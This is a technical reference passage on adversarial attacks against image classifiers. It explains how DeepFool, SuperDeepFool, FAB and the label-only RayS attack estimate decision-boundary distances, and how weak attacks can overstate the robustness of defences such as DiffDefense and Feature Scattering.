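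DeepFool selects the wrong class itself, so the tester cannot specify a target label. It also needs a gradient for every class it considers, which takes a lot of computation for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The CleverHans library, which Papernot, Faghri and colleagues describe in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), lets the tester set how many classes to consider. If those classes don't include the nearest one, the measured distance may be too large.

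### The experiments of 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues summarised a network's robustness in one number, the average relative size of the change:

ρ = mean over test images of ‖r(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂.

For the single input of the linear two-pixel example, this is 0.134/0.707, or about 0.19. They measured ρ for six networks without defences and compared DeepFool with two earlier attacks. One was the fast gradient sign method, and the other was the optimisation attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which solves a series of minimisation problems for each image. The table gives ρ and the time per image:

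| Network and dataset | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Optimisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20; 110 ms | 1.0; 20 ms | 0.25; over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11; 50 ms | 0.39; 10 ms | 0.12; over 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023; 1,100 ms | 0.12; 180 ms | 0.024; over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030; 220 ms | 0.13; 50 ms | 0.039; over 7 s |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027; 510 ms | 0.035; 50 ms | no figure |
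| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019; 800 ms | 0.047; 80 ms | no figure |

DeepFool found slightly smaller changes than the optimisation attack and took a small fraction of the time. It usually needed no more than three steps. On GoogLeNet, a change about 500 times smaller than the image was enough to alter the label.

The comparison with the fast gradient sign method was less even. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave that method one step size for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90 percent of them. Images that were easy to fool were therefore changed more than necessary, while DeepFool fitted its change to each image. The fast gradient sign method also changes all pixels, which makes its changes larger than necessary under ℓ2. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, its changes were 3.5 to 5 times as large as DeepFool's under ℓ2, and 1.9 to 3 times as large under ℓ∞, the norm it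 is designed for.

The measure ρ is awkward for checking a modern robustness claim. It divides by the length of the image, so it isn't directly comparable with a budget ε. It also averages over all test images, including those the network already gets wrong. For these images, which made up 42.6 percent of CaffeNet's test set, DeepFool estimates the distance at which the wrong label changes.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also showed how a poor distance estimate can mislead. They trained the Network in Network model further on fast-gradient-sign examples and measured its robustness with both the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool after each extra pass through the data. The fast gradient sign method overstated the benefit of this training and missed a loss of robustness after the first pass, which DeepFool detected. Training on DeepFool examples instead raised ρ by about 40 percent on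 this model and 50 percent on the MNIST networks. But they again measured ρ with DeepFool, so this gain may partly reflect resistance to DeepFool in particular.

### From distances to a robustness curve

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget ε. A tester can estimate the whole curve from the distances found by running DeepFool once on each correctly labelled image, using the same norm as the claim. Before measuring these distances, the tester clips the perturbed images to valid pixel values, because DeepFool's formulas ignore pixel limits, and checks that the model still mislabels them. If the attack fails on an image, that image counts as robust at every budget.

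A line search can shorten the distances with little computation. The tester moves each adversarial image back along the straight line towards the original and keeps the closest point found that the model still misclassifies. This removes the overshoot but cannot correct a poor direction.

Like any attack result, the curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a high curve may only mean that DeepFool found larger perturbations than necessary.

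### Why high accuracy "against DeepFool" can mislead

DeepFool stops just past the boundary, so a tiny further change can restore the correct label. In the linear two-pixel case, the ℓ2 version with overshoot ends at (0.3776, 0.4388), where f = −0.006. Adding 1/255 to the first pixel, one brightness step in an ordinary image file, raises f to about 0.002 and restores the correct label. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 would end at (0.35, 0.35), where f = −0.15, and restoring the label would take 20 such steps. A defence that adds slight noise or cleans up its input can therefore score very well against already generated DeepFool images without moving the boundary.

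*DiffDefense* (Silva, Seidenari and Del Bimbo, 2023) describes a defence that uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image step by step. The defence adjusts the noise until the generated image resembles the input, and the classifier then labels the generated image instead of the input. On MNIST, accuracy under DeepFool was 0.95 percent without the defence and 98.16 percent with it.

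Silva and colleagues most likely ran DeepFool on the classifier alone and then passed the resulting images through the reconstruction. They never state that DeepFool attacked the two together, their algorithm takes a finished adversarial image as its input, and they describe the attack as noise crafted to mislead the classifier. The second figure, 98.16 percent, would be impressive if the attack had targeted both. If it targeted only the classifier, the figure measures how often the reconstruction removes a change that was not designed to survive it.

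One of the paper's control experiments supports this reading. The original classifier, with no defence, was 97.17 percent accurate on DeepFool images made using a different classifier. Switching classifiers therefore protected against DeepFool almost as well as the diffusion model did. The larger changes made by PGD and the fast gradient sign method transferred better, reducing the undefended classifier's accuracy to 51.28 percent and 15.81 percent respectively. The diffusion defence also did better against DeepFool than against PGD (95.94 percent) or the fast gradient sign method (89.95 percent), both of which could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

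DeepFool has no budget and keeps going until the label changes. If adversarial training doubles the distance to the boundary, DeepFool makes a change twice as large, and accuracy still falls to nearly zero. Silva and colleagues also misread this result. They tested a classifier with adversarial training, found that its accuracy under DeepFool was only 5.81 percent, and concluded that the training had not helped at all. The same classifier kept 79.59 percent accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.3. The sizes of DeepFool's changes would have been informative, but Silva and colleagues report only the accuracy.

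### The 2019 comparison

DeepFool can also give badly wrong estimates when the tester uses it as intended. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, compared it with PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and their own attack, all under ℓ2. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change to the input and a penalty that applies while the model still predicts the correct label. It searches for the weight that gives the smallest successful change.

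Their own attack exploits the structure of networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is exactly linear inside each of an enormous number of regions, so an algorithm can reliably find the smallest adversarial change within any one region, as in the linear case above. The attack starts with a training image of another class and moves it as close to the target image as it can while the network still assigns the wrong label. It then samples points near the best adversarial example so far, searches the region around each point for the smallest adversarial change, and keeps any improvement. It checks up to 500 regions from each starting image.

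The results for one MNIST network were startling. Mądry and colleagues had trained it to withstand ℓ∞ changes, and its clean accuracy was 98.4 percent. On 500 test images, the four attacks gave these robust accuracies:

| ℓ2 budget | DeepFool | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 iterations | Linear-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 93.2% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% |
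| 2.0 | 91.8% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 90.4% | 24.8% | 53.8% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 84.8% | 6.4% | 46.8% | 0% |

At a budget of 2.5, the linear-region attack found adversarial examples for 498 of the 500 images, while DeepFool's results suggested that 452 were safe. A tester who used only DeepFool would have concluded that ℓ∞ training also gives excellent ℓ2 robustness. The finding does not refute the claim that the network is ℓ∞-robust, because that claim concerns a different threat model.

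DeepFool's errors were smaller on CIFAR-10. Over three networks and five budgets, its estimates of robust accuracy averaged 8.1 points above the lowest found by any attack, compared with 31.4 points on MNIST. Its largest error on CIFAR-10 was 12.2 points, while that of PGD with 10,000 restarts was 20.4 points, so PGD is not always the better check. For instance, at a budget of 1.25, one network trained against ℓ2 changes kept 30.2 percent accuracy under PGD, 22.4 percent under DeepFool and 11.4 percent under Carlini-Wagner.

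DeepFool is appealing largely because it is fast. Croce and colleagues ran it on 500 CIFAR-10 images in less than a minute and obtained distances for every budget at once. PGD with 10,000 restarts took about 18 hours for a single budget, while Carlini-Wagner took 55 hours in total and the linear-region attack took 150 hours. Few testers could spend 150 hours on each network in a large set, so later researchers looked for attacks that would keep most of DeepFool's speed without its errors.

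### FAB and other searches along the boundary

Croce and Hein published the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) in 2020. Like DeepFool, it uses the gradient to approximate the nearby boundary with a flat surface, but it also keeps the original image in the calculation. At each step it projects both the current point and the original image onto the flat surface, within the valid range of pixel values, and moves to a weighted mix of the two projections. When it reaches a point with a wrong label, it saves the point if it is the closest to the original so far, then steps part of the way back towards the original and continues.

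In the curved example, projecting the original image gives a better distance estimate than projecting the current point. After one step, DeepFool is at (0.7, 0.2). Projecting that point onto the new flat surface gives (0.692, 0.174), which is 0.250 from the original image. Projecting the original image onto the same surface gives (0.732, 0.162), which is past the true boundary and only 0.247 from the original. The true minimum distance is 0.245.

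Other attacks vary the size of the change during the search. The DDN attack, which works only under ℓ2, looks for a change within a given size that produces a wrong label, and shrinks that size as it goes. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Roli and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to other norms with an attack called FMN. Unlike the older Brendel-Bethge attack, FMN does not need an adversarial image to start from.

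### SuperDeepFool

The smallest ℓ2 change ends exactly on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023), which shares an author with DeepFool, reports tests in which DeepFool's changes often had neither property.

Researchers gradually shrank DeepFool's changes to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18 network. The share of fooled images dropped sharply only when the changes had shrunk to about 90 percent of their original size. If the changes had ended on the boundary, the slightest shrinking would have restored the original labels. The researchers also measured the cosine of the angle between each change and the perpendicular to the boundary, where 1 means the change is exactly perpendicular to the boundary. The average was 0.89 for the small LeNet network, but only 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for a larger network,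 WRN-28-10. DeepFool's geometric method therefore worked well on the kind of network common in 2015 and much worse on later ones.

Their remedy adds one step. Ordinary DeepFool first runs until it finds a point x̃ with a wrong label. The algorithm then computes w, the perpendicular to the boundary at x̃, and keeps only the part of the change that points along w:

x = x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖₂²) · w,

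where x₀ is the original image. If the new point has the original label again, the algorithm repeats both stages from there. In the curved example, this one step shortens DeepFool's change from 0.251 to 0.246 and leaves the label wrong.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the attacks on several networks. The table shows the median ℓ2 distance for three of the networks, with the number of gradient computations per image in brackets. The MNIST network's designers had trained it to be highly robust.

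| Attack | CIFAR-10, normal training | ImageNet, adversarial training | MNIST, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 1.36 (34) | 5.31 (43) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 1.17 (52,000) | failed on 95% of images |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 1.10 (1,000) | 1.46 (1,000) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.82 (1,000) | 1.34 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.81 (900) | 3.34 (10,000) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) | 1.26 (1,000) |
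| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.80 (49) | 1.37 (52) |

DeepFool's distances were 1.7 to 3.9 times as large as SuperDeepFool's. The gaps among the newer attacks were mostly small, so SuperDeepFool's main advantage is that it needs little computation. On the MNIST network, ALMA, which uses a penalty to handle the wrong-label requirement, found smaller changes than SuperDeepFool but needed about 20 times as much computation. FMN's median there also looks better than SuperDeepFool's, but FMN failed on 11 percent of the images.

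Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also replaced AutoAttack's targeted version of Auto-PGD with SuperDeepFool and tested six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The modified suite needed fewer gradients on all six. Robust accuracy fell on four networks, by up to 4.2 points, stayed the same on one and rose by 0.8 points on the other. These results deserve some caution, because the researchers also say that the two attacks fooled almost the same images, with only a handful of differences among 1,000, whereas a gap of 4.2 points would amount to 42 images.

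### DeepFool among current attacks

In independent tests on five CIFAR-10 networks, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ranked DeepFool among the five worst attacks under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It scored each attack from 0 to 100 by how close its robustness curve came to the one built from the smallest adversarial change that any tested attack had found for each image. Under ℓ2, two DeepFool implementations scored 40.6 and 32.3, while the top attack, DDN, scored 92.9. Under ℓ∞, DeepFool scored 46.8, while the top attack, a targeted form of Auto-PGD, scored 97.6.

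The better ℓ2 implementation found an adversarial example for 98.6 percent of the images, so its low score is mostly due to changes that were larger than necessary. One network with a defence that obscures gradients also lowered DeepFool's average, since DeepFool scored about 1 on it, as did FAB. Without that network, DeepFool's ℓ2 average would still be only about 50. On four of the five networks, DeepFool used fewer than 200 of the 2,000 network passes the benchmark allowed per image.

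The ℓ∞ results also reverse the 2015 ranking, with the fast gradient sign method scoring 62.9, well above DeepFool. Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest successful step size for each image, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used the same size for all images, so the earlier comparison probably understated how effective a single gradient step can be.

A follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), names DDN, Auto-PGD, PDPGD and σ-zero as the attacks that consistently did best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. σ-zero minimises the number of altered pixels, so it measures distance differently from DeepFool. Auto-PGD is the only one of the four that works within a fixed budget. AttackBench did not include SuperDeepFool, so the evidence that SuperDeepFool is superior still comes from the researchers who designed it.

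## Evidence from RayS, which searches with predicted labels only

PGD, DeepFool and their successors follow gradients, and a defender can make gradients useless without moving the decision boundary. RayS, short for "Ray Searching", uses only predicted labels to estimate how far an image is from the decision boundary under ℓ∞. Chen and Gu designed it to attack systems that reveal only a label, and they also recommend it as a way to detect defences that withstand gradient attacks without being robust.

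### Why labels give an attacker so little

For a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker gets 3,072 numbers from one gradient, one for each pixel value, but learns from one label only whether the classifier is still right. Far from the boundary, small changes to the image don't change the label. For example, the two-pixel classifier f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.2 gives the same label everywhere within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 from (0.5, 0.5), so an attacker could try a hundred changes smaller than that and learn only that none of them works.

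Label-only attacks therefore gather information at the boundary, where a tiny change can alter the label. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues does this with a random walk. OPT, an attack by Cheng and colleagues, instead uses rays, which are straight lines from the original image. The radius of a ray in direction d, written g(d), is the distance along it at which the label changes. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest radius.

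OPT measures each radius by binary search and estimates the gradient of g by measuring the radius again in slightly different directions. If one binary search needs 10 queries, measuring 20 nearby directions needs 200, and this yields only one noisy gradient estimate. Cheng and colleagues' later attack, SignOPT, uses one query per nearby direction to check only whether the radius grows or shrinks. HSJA uses similar yes-or-no checks to improve on the Boundary Attack. OPT, SignOPT and HSJA were built mainly for ℓ2, although most robustness claims use ℓ∞.

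### How RayS searches

RayS also searches for the direction with the smallest radius, but without estimating a gradient. It tries only directions in which every entry is +1 or −1, so every pixel value changes by the same amount, up or down. These directions point to the corners of the ℓ∞ budget, which is a cube around the image.

For a linear classifier, the smallest ℓ∞ change always lies in one of these directions, as the formula −f(x) · sign(w)/‖w‖₁ from the DeepFool section shows. For deep networks, Chen and Gu cite an empirical finding by Moon and colleagues that PGD's solutions lie mostly at the corners. The restriction still leaves 2^3072 directions for a CIFAR-10 image, too many for RayS to try them all.

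The basic version begins with the direction (1, …, 1) and an infinite best radius. It then goes through the entries in turn:

1. Flip the sign of one entry of the best direction so far.
2. Query the classifier once at the best radius along the new direction. If the label is still correct, discard the new direction and move on to the next entry.
3. If the label is wrong, use binary search to find the radius at which it changes.
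4. If the new radius is smaller, keep the new direction and its radius.

Chen and Gu call step 2 the fast check. If the label is still correct at the best radius so far, the new direction presumably reaches the boundary only further out, so the attack doesn't need to find its exact radius. Most flips fail once the attack has found a good direction, and each failure takes one query instead of a binary search.

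The binary search keeps two radii, a start where the label is correct and an end where it is wrong, and queries the classifier on the image at their midpoint. The midpoint becomes the new end if the label is wrong and the new start if it is correct. The search stops when the two radii are close enough and returns the end, so the image at the returned radius is mislabeled.

The pseudocode in Chen and Gu's paper swaps these two rules, but their released code has them right. Suppose the boundary is at 0.2 and the search begins with the interval from 0 to 0.3. Under the printed rules, the correctly labelled midpoint 0.15 becomes the new upper end, then the next midpoint, 0.075, does too, and the search converges to zero. A tester who programmed the attack from the paper would report a distance of almost zero without having found an adversarial example. The printed loop counter is also wrong.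 If it is taken literally, the basic version never flips the last pixel value.

With the correct rules, the basic version runs as follows on the two-pixel classifier. The image is (0.5, 0.5), radii are in ℓ∞ units, and the binary search stops at a tolerance of 0.001.

| Direction tried | Point of the fast check | f at that point | Result | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | −0.2 | radius 0.3 | 11 |
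| (−1, −1) | (0.2, 0.2) | −0.6 | radius 0.1 | 10 |
| (1, −1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.4 | dropped | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 | dropped | 1 |

The first check uses an infinite radius, and clipping to valid pixel values gives the point (0, 1). Along (−1, 1), the first pixel lowers f by twice the radius while the second raises it by the radius, so f reaches zero at a radius of 0.3. Flipping the second sign makes both pixels lower f, and the radius falls to 0.1, the true distance. The next two flips each fail the fast check. RayS finds the exact distance in 23 queries without using the formula for f.

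RayS would take exactly the same steps if the classifier computed its probabilities from 1,000 · f, the scaling that stalled PGD with cross-entropy, or if it output only +1 or −1, because neither change alters a predicted label.

### From large blocks to single pixel values

Flipping one value at a time is slow for an image with thousands of them. Earlier researchers had noticed that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so Chen and Gu flip whole blocks of values at once. The entire image is one block in the first stage, and the number of blocks doubles with each stage until every block contains a single value. Chen and Gu used this version in all their experiments.

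On the two-pixel classifier, the block-wise version finds the best direction with its first flip, which changes (1, 1) to (−1, −1) and gives a radius of 0.1. It succeeds this quickly partly because both weights in f have the same sign. If the weights were 2 and −1, the best direction would be (−1, 1), and the attack would need a second stage to flip one pixel without the other.

In the released code, the first query for any image is an entirely black picture, because a step of infinite length in the direction (−1, …, −1) sets every pixel value to zero. If the classifier gives the black picture a different label from the original, the attack searches between the two pictures for the boundary. Otherwise it moves on to half-image blocks. On CIFAR-10 the attack makes 3,583 flips before it reaches single values, and each flip takes at least one query. An attack limited to a few thousand queries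 may therefore never reach that stage.

The tester only has to choose the query limit. RayS has no step size to tune and no loss to choose, so it avoids two common reasons that PGD attacks fail.

Chen and Gu also argue that a radius is a better guide than a loss. Suppose two altered images both give the true class a probability of 0.5. One wrong class has a probability of 0.49 in the first image, while five wrong classes have 0.1 each in the second. Cross-entropy is the same for both, but a slight further change would probably fool the classifier only on the first. Comparing two points on the decision boundary is simpler, because the one closer to the original is always better. This argument applies equally to OPT, SignOPT and HSJA, so it does not explain why RayS does better than they do.

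### What the local-optimum theorem guarantees

Chen and Gu call a direction a local optimum if no single sign flip gives a smaller radius. They prove that the basic version of RayS, given enough queries, returns such a direction. Their proof is that if one flip could still shorten the radius, the attack would find it on its next pass through the entries, so it would not have finished.

A local optimum can be far from the best direction. The theorem covers only the directions that differ from a given one by a single sign flip, and a CIFAR-10 direction has just 3,072 of these. Suppose another two-pixel classifier is correct as long as x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.6 and 1.2, and the image is again (0.5, 0.5). The nearest adversarial example is just past (0.6, 0.6), at a distance of 0.1. The block-wise version first tries (−1, −1) and finds a radius of 0.2. It then flips each sign separately, but raising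 one pixel while lowering the other keeps the sum at 1, so the label never changes. The attack stays at 0.2, twice the true distance, and a tester with a budget of 0.15 would wrongly count the image as robust.

PGD users can try to escape such traps with random restarts. RayS always starts from the same direction and makes no random choices, so a second run on a deterministic classifier gives the same result. A tester would have to change the starting direction by hand. In this example, starting from (−1, −1) would work, since the first flip would give the direction (1, 1) and a radius of 0.1.

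### Tests on undefended networks

Chen and Gu compared RayS with the three earlier attacks on four networks without defences. For each network they chose 1,000 test images at random from those it labelled correctly, and they allowed at most 10,000 queries per image. An attack succeeded once it found an adversarial example within the ℓ∞ budget, which was 0.3 for MNIST, 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. The table gives the success rate, followed by the median number of queries among successful attacks:

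| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Inception V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 20.9%; 2,617 | 31.0%; 1,531 | 14.2%; 655.5 | 21.9%; 1,674 |
| SignOPT | 62.8%; 3,187.5 | 60.1%; 1,649 | 36.0%; 2,434 | 39.9%; 1,625 |
| HSJA | 91.2%; 154 | 99.7%; 714 | 19.9%; 183 | 23.7%; 362 |
| RayS | 100%; 47 | 99.8%; 343.5 | 99.8%; 296 | 98.9%; 370 |

PGD, which has full access to the gradients, succeeded on every image. RayS's success rate was within about one percentage point of PGD's on all four networks. HSJA matched RayS's success rate on CIFAR-10 but needed about twice as many queries, and on ImageNet it failed on more than three quarters of the images.

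The medians can mislead because they leave out failed attacks. On ResNet-50, HSJA's median was 183 queries and RayS's was 296, but HSJA broke only 199 of the 1,000 images. It had therefore broken about 100 images by its 183rd query, while RayS had broken about 500 by its 296th. HSJA was quick on the easiest images and failed on most of the rest. Some images also took RayS many more queries than usual. On CIFAR-10, its mean was 792.8 queries, more than double its median.

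The comparison favours RayS in one respect, since its rivals come from research on ℓ2 attacks. Chen and Gu acknowledge that SignOPT's weak results under ℓ∞ do not contradict the better ℓ2 results in its original paper. They also ran all the attacks themselves. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) tested RayS independently in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*. With a budget of 8/255, it reduced the accuracy of another undefended CIFAR-10 network from 94.78 to 0.04 percent.

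These results show only that labels can be enough to find adversarial examples on undefended networks, where such examples are plentiful. On adversarially trained networks, where they are scarcer, RayS sometimes finds fewer than PGD and sometimes many more.

### Average decision boundary distance

Since RayS estimates a distance for each image, Chen and Gu also report the average over all test images, which they call the average decision boundary distance (ADBD). To compute it, they let the attack keep shortening the radius until it runs out of queries, even after it finds an adversarial example within the perturbation budget.

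Unlike ADBD, the average distortion that many attack papers report covers only successful adversarial examples, so it depends on the budget. The ten images from the start of this reference had distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.035, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so their ADBD is 0.0425 at any budget. Excluding the first image, which is already misclassified, an attack that finds the smallest changes succeeds on three images at a budget of 0.031, with an average distortion of 0.02. At a budget of 0.05, it succeeds on six and the average rises to about 0.031, although the images and the classifier are the same.

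Average distortion is even less informative for attacks that use their whole budget. Chen and Gu left it out of their results for defended networks because it was always very close to the budget of 0.031.

Like any mean distance, ADBD does not determine robust accuracy. Two networks on the leaderboard that Chen and Gu published with their code have the same ADBD of 0.0403, but under RayS at a budget of 0.031, one keeps 57.3 percent accuracy and the other 55.1 percent.

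ADBD also depends heavily on the attack. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, SignOPT gave an ADBD of 0.202, HSJA gave 0.060 and RayS gave 0.038. As with DeepFool's distances, a high ADBD may only reflect a poor search, and a low query limit can also inflate it. Chen and Gu say ADBD is valid only for label-only attacks, but this seems too narrow, because DeepFool, FAB and other minimum-distance attacks also estimate a distance for every image.

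### How the search can fail

Both the fast check and the binary search assume that a ray crosses the decision boundary only once, so that the label is correct up to some radius and wrong beyond it. With a deep network, a ray may cross the boundary more than once. Suppose the best radius so far is 0.1, and along a new direction the label is wrong between 0.05 and 0.08 but correct again at 0.1. The fast check gets a correct label at 0.1 and discards the direction, although it contains an adversarial example at half the best radius.

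Binary search can skip such a pocket in the same way. Suppose the label is also wrong from 0.3 onwards and the search starts with the interval from 0 to 0.4. The label is correct at the first midpoint, 0.2, so the search continues only between 0.2 and 0.4 and returns 0.3. The local-optimum theorem relies on the same assumption, because a flip that the fast check wrongly rejects could have shortened the radius.

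On a deterministic classifier, these errors can only make the distance too large, so RayS's robust accuracy figure is an upper bound, like PGD's.

Random outputs cause a worse problem. Suppose a defence adds random noise to each input, and this makes the classifier mislabel one query in twenty at points where it is normally right. A binary search that makes ten queries at such points has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one wrong label. The search then moves its end to a point that the classifier normally labels correctly, and looks only closer to the image. The final radius is too small, so directions that are real improvements later fail the fast check because their boundaries lie beyond that radius. A tester could repeat every query and take the majority label, but querying each point five times would make the attack use five times as many queries.

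A related weakness appears when a defence alters images after the attack has finished. Wu and colleagues ran several attacks on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, then added random noise to the resulting adversarial images, using the same 8/255 limit as the attacks. Accuracy on the RayS images rose from 0.04 to 79.15 percent because they were too close to the boundary to remain adversarial after a further change. Accuracy on the PGD images stayed at zero, so the noise hadn't made the network robust.

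Wu and colleagues attribute this to RayS stopping as soon as it succeeds, to save queries. Its binary search probably matters more, because it is designed to move each example back to the edge of the correct region. DeepFool's examples failed for the same reason, and accuracy on them rose from 0.83 to 74.57 percent. A tester with queries left could move a RayS example further along its ray and check that the label stays wrong.

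Searching along corner directions also makes RayS specific to the ℓ∞ norm. For example, a classifier might depend on only one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and change its label when that value changes by 0.1. The smallest change that flips the label then has an ℓ2 length of 0.1, but RayS would change all 3,072 values by 0.1, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 5.5. Both changes have an ℓ∞ length of 0.1, so RayS would find the exact ℓ∞ distance but overestimate the ℓ2 distance by a factor of about 55.

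### The cost of label-only attacks

Chen and Gu tested defended networks on 1,000 images and allowed 40,000 queries per image, or up to 40 million forward passes in total. PGD with 100 steps and five restarts would need 500,000 forward passes on the same images, plus as many backward passes to compute the gradients.

According to Wu and colleagues, RayS and the score-based Square attack can take 20 to 30 hours on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with one NVIDIA V100 GPU, whereas PGD takes a few seconds. The figure for PGD is probably too low. Their PGD used 20 steps, so even a RayS run with 40,000 queries per image would need only 2,000 times as many forward passes. Dividing 20 hours by 2,000 gives 36 seconds for PGD's forward passes alone. Even so, a tester can try many PGD settings in an hour, while a full RayS run takes about a day.

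Chen and Gu suggest using 1,000 images for a quick check instead of the full test set, which takes a tenth of the computation. The smaller sample adds the statistical uncertainty of about three percentage points described earlier.

An outside attacker has to send all these queries to someone else's system, which may charge for them or limit their number. Some defences also keep a history of queries and try to recognise an attack in progress. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, by Ali, Azad and colleagues, reports that these defences vary in how well they work. A defender testing their own network faces none of these obstacles and pays only for computing time.

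### Later decision-based attacks

RayS appeared when researchers were publishing new black-box attacks every few months. In *Back in Black*, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) surveyed 20 such attacks from 2019 to 2021, seven of which, including RayS and HSJA, were decision-based. They complain that papers on new attacks often omit comparisons with the best existing ones. Because each success rate depends on the threat model, they also explain when rates from different papers can be compared.

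Several later attacks returned to the continuous search over directions that RayS had abandoned. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, combine it with a surrogate model, a separate network whose gradients the attacker can compute. These gradients suggest promising directions on the target, so the attacker doesn't have to find every direction from labels alone, but the surrogate must resemble the target closely enough. Defenders testing their own network can usually compute its real gradients, so the method matters mainly to outside attackers. Xu, Cheng and colleagues, in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, still describe the number of queries as a major obstacle to practical use.

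Newer attacks still use RayS as a component. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, adapted it to targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, and found that plain RayS did not consistently beat existing ones. RayS must find a ray that reaches the chosen class before it can start shortening the radius. Few rays do, whereas most eventually reach some wrong class, so an untargeted attack can start from almost any direction.

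GuidedRay finds a starting direction using an image that the classifier already assigns to the target class. For each pixel value, it sets the sign to +1 if this reference image is brighter than the original and −1 if it is darker. The attack also varies the reference image to produce a diverse set of directions, tests each with a single query, and starts RayS's ordinary search from the first one that works.

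Yuan and colleagues tested the idea behind this on 5,000 images from each of three datasets. They compared directions derived from an image of the target class with directions derived from an image of some other class, and counted how often each ray reached the target class at any distance:

| Dataset | Reference from another class | Reference from the target class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.48% | 38.66% |
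| CIFAR-100 | 3.60% | 11.86% |
| ImageNet | 0.52% | 10.12% |

The benefit grows with the number of classes. If attempts were independent, an attacker on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, would need about 190 attempts on average with references from other classes, but only about 10 with references from the target class. In Yuan and colleagues' own tests, GuidedRay had a higher success rate than five other decision-based attacks at 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries on all three datasets.

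Most robustness claims concern untargeted attacks, for which a starting direction is easy to find, so GuidedRay adds little to what RayS can show about them. But a tester who used plain RayS to check a claim about targeted attacks could mistake a failure to find a starting direction for robustness.

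## Where the three attacks disagree, and why

An attacker who sees only labels knows less than one who can also compute gradients, so a label-only attack should not break more images than a gradient attack within the same budget. If it does, the gradient attack has missed adversarial examples. Chen and Gu ran PGD and RayS on five published CIFAR-10 defences, and RayS broke more images than PGD on three of them.

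### Five defences

All five defences train a network on altered images. Ordinary adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, uses PGD to make those images, and TRADES modifies this method to balance clean accuracy against robustness. Sensible Adversarial Training stops altering a training image as soon as the network mislabels it. Feature Scattering, the Zhang and Wang defence whose robustness PGD overestimated in earlier sections, makes its altered images without using labels. Adversarial Interpolation Training alters the labels as well as the images.

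| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | RayS | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 50.6% | 54.0% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 91.9% | 60.1% | 42.5% | 34.2% |
| Feature Scattering | 91.3% | 70.4% | 44.5% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.0% | 75.3% | 46.9% | 36.5% |

Chen and Gu measured the first three columns on 1,000 random test images, with a budget of 0.031. The last column comes from Croce and Hein, who ran their AutoAttack suite on all 10,000 test images, so differences of two or three points between the two papers mean little. On adversarial training, PGD left 50.6 percent accuracy in Chen and Gu's test but about 45 percent in Croce and Hein's. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain that gap, so the two teams probably tested different copies of the network.

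PGD and RayS give different rankings of the defences. The three newer defences look better than adversarial training and TRADES under PGD, with Adversarial Interpolation leading by about 5 points, but all three fall below both older methods under RayS. Their accuracy is 18 to 28 points lower under RayS than under PGD. Against adversarial training and TRADES, RayS is slightly less effective than PGD, as expected of an attack with less information.

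HSJA, a label-only attack, was weak against adversarial training, leaving it with 76.8 percent accuracy compared with 50.6 percent under PGD. Yet it cut the accuracy of Adversarial Interpolation to 70.5 percent, almost 5 points lower than PGD did, a sign that PGD had overstated this defense's robustness.

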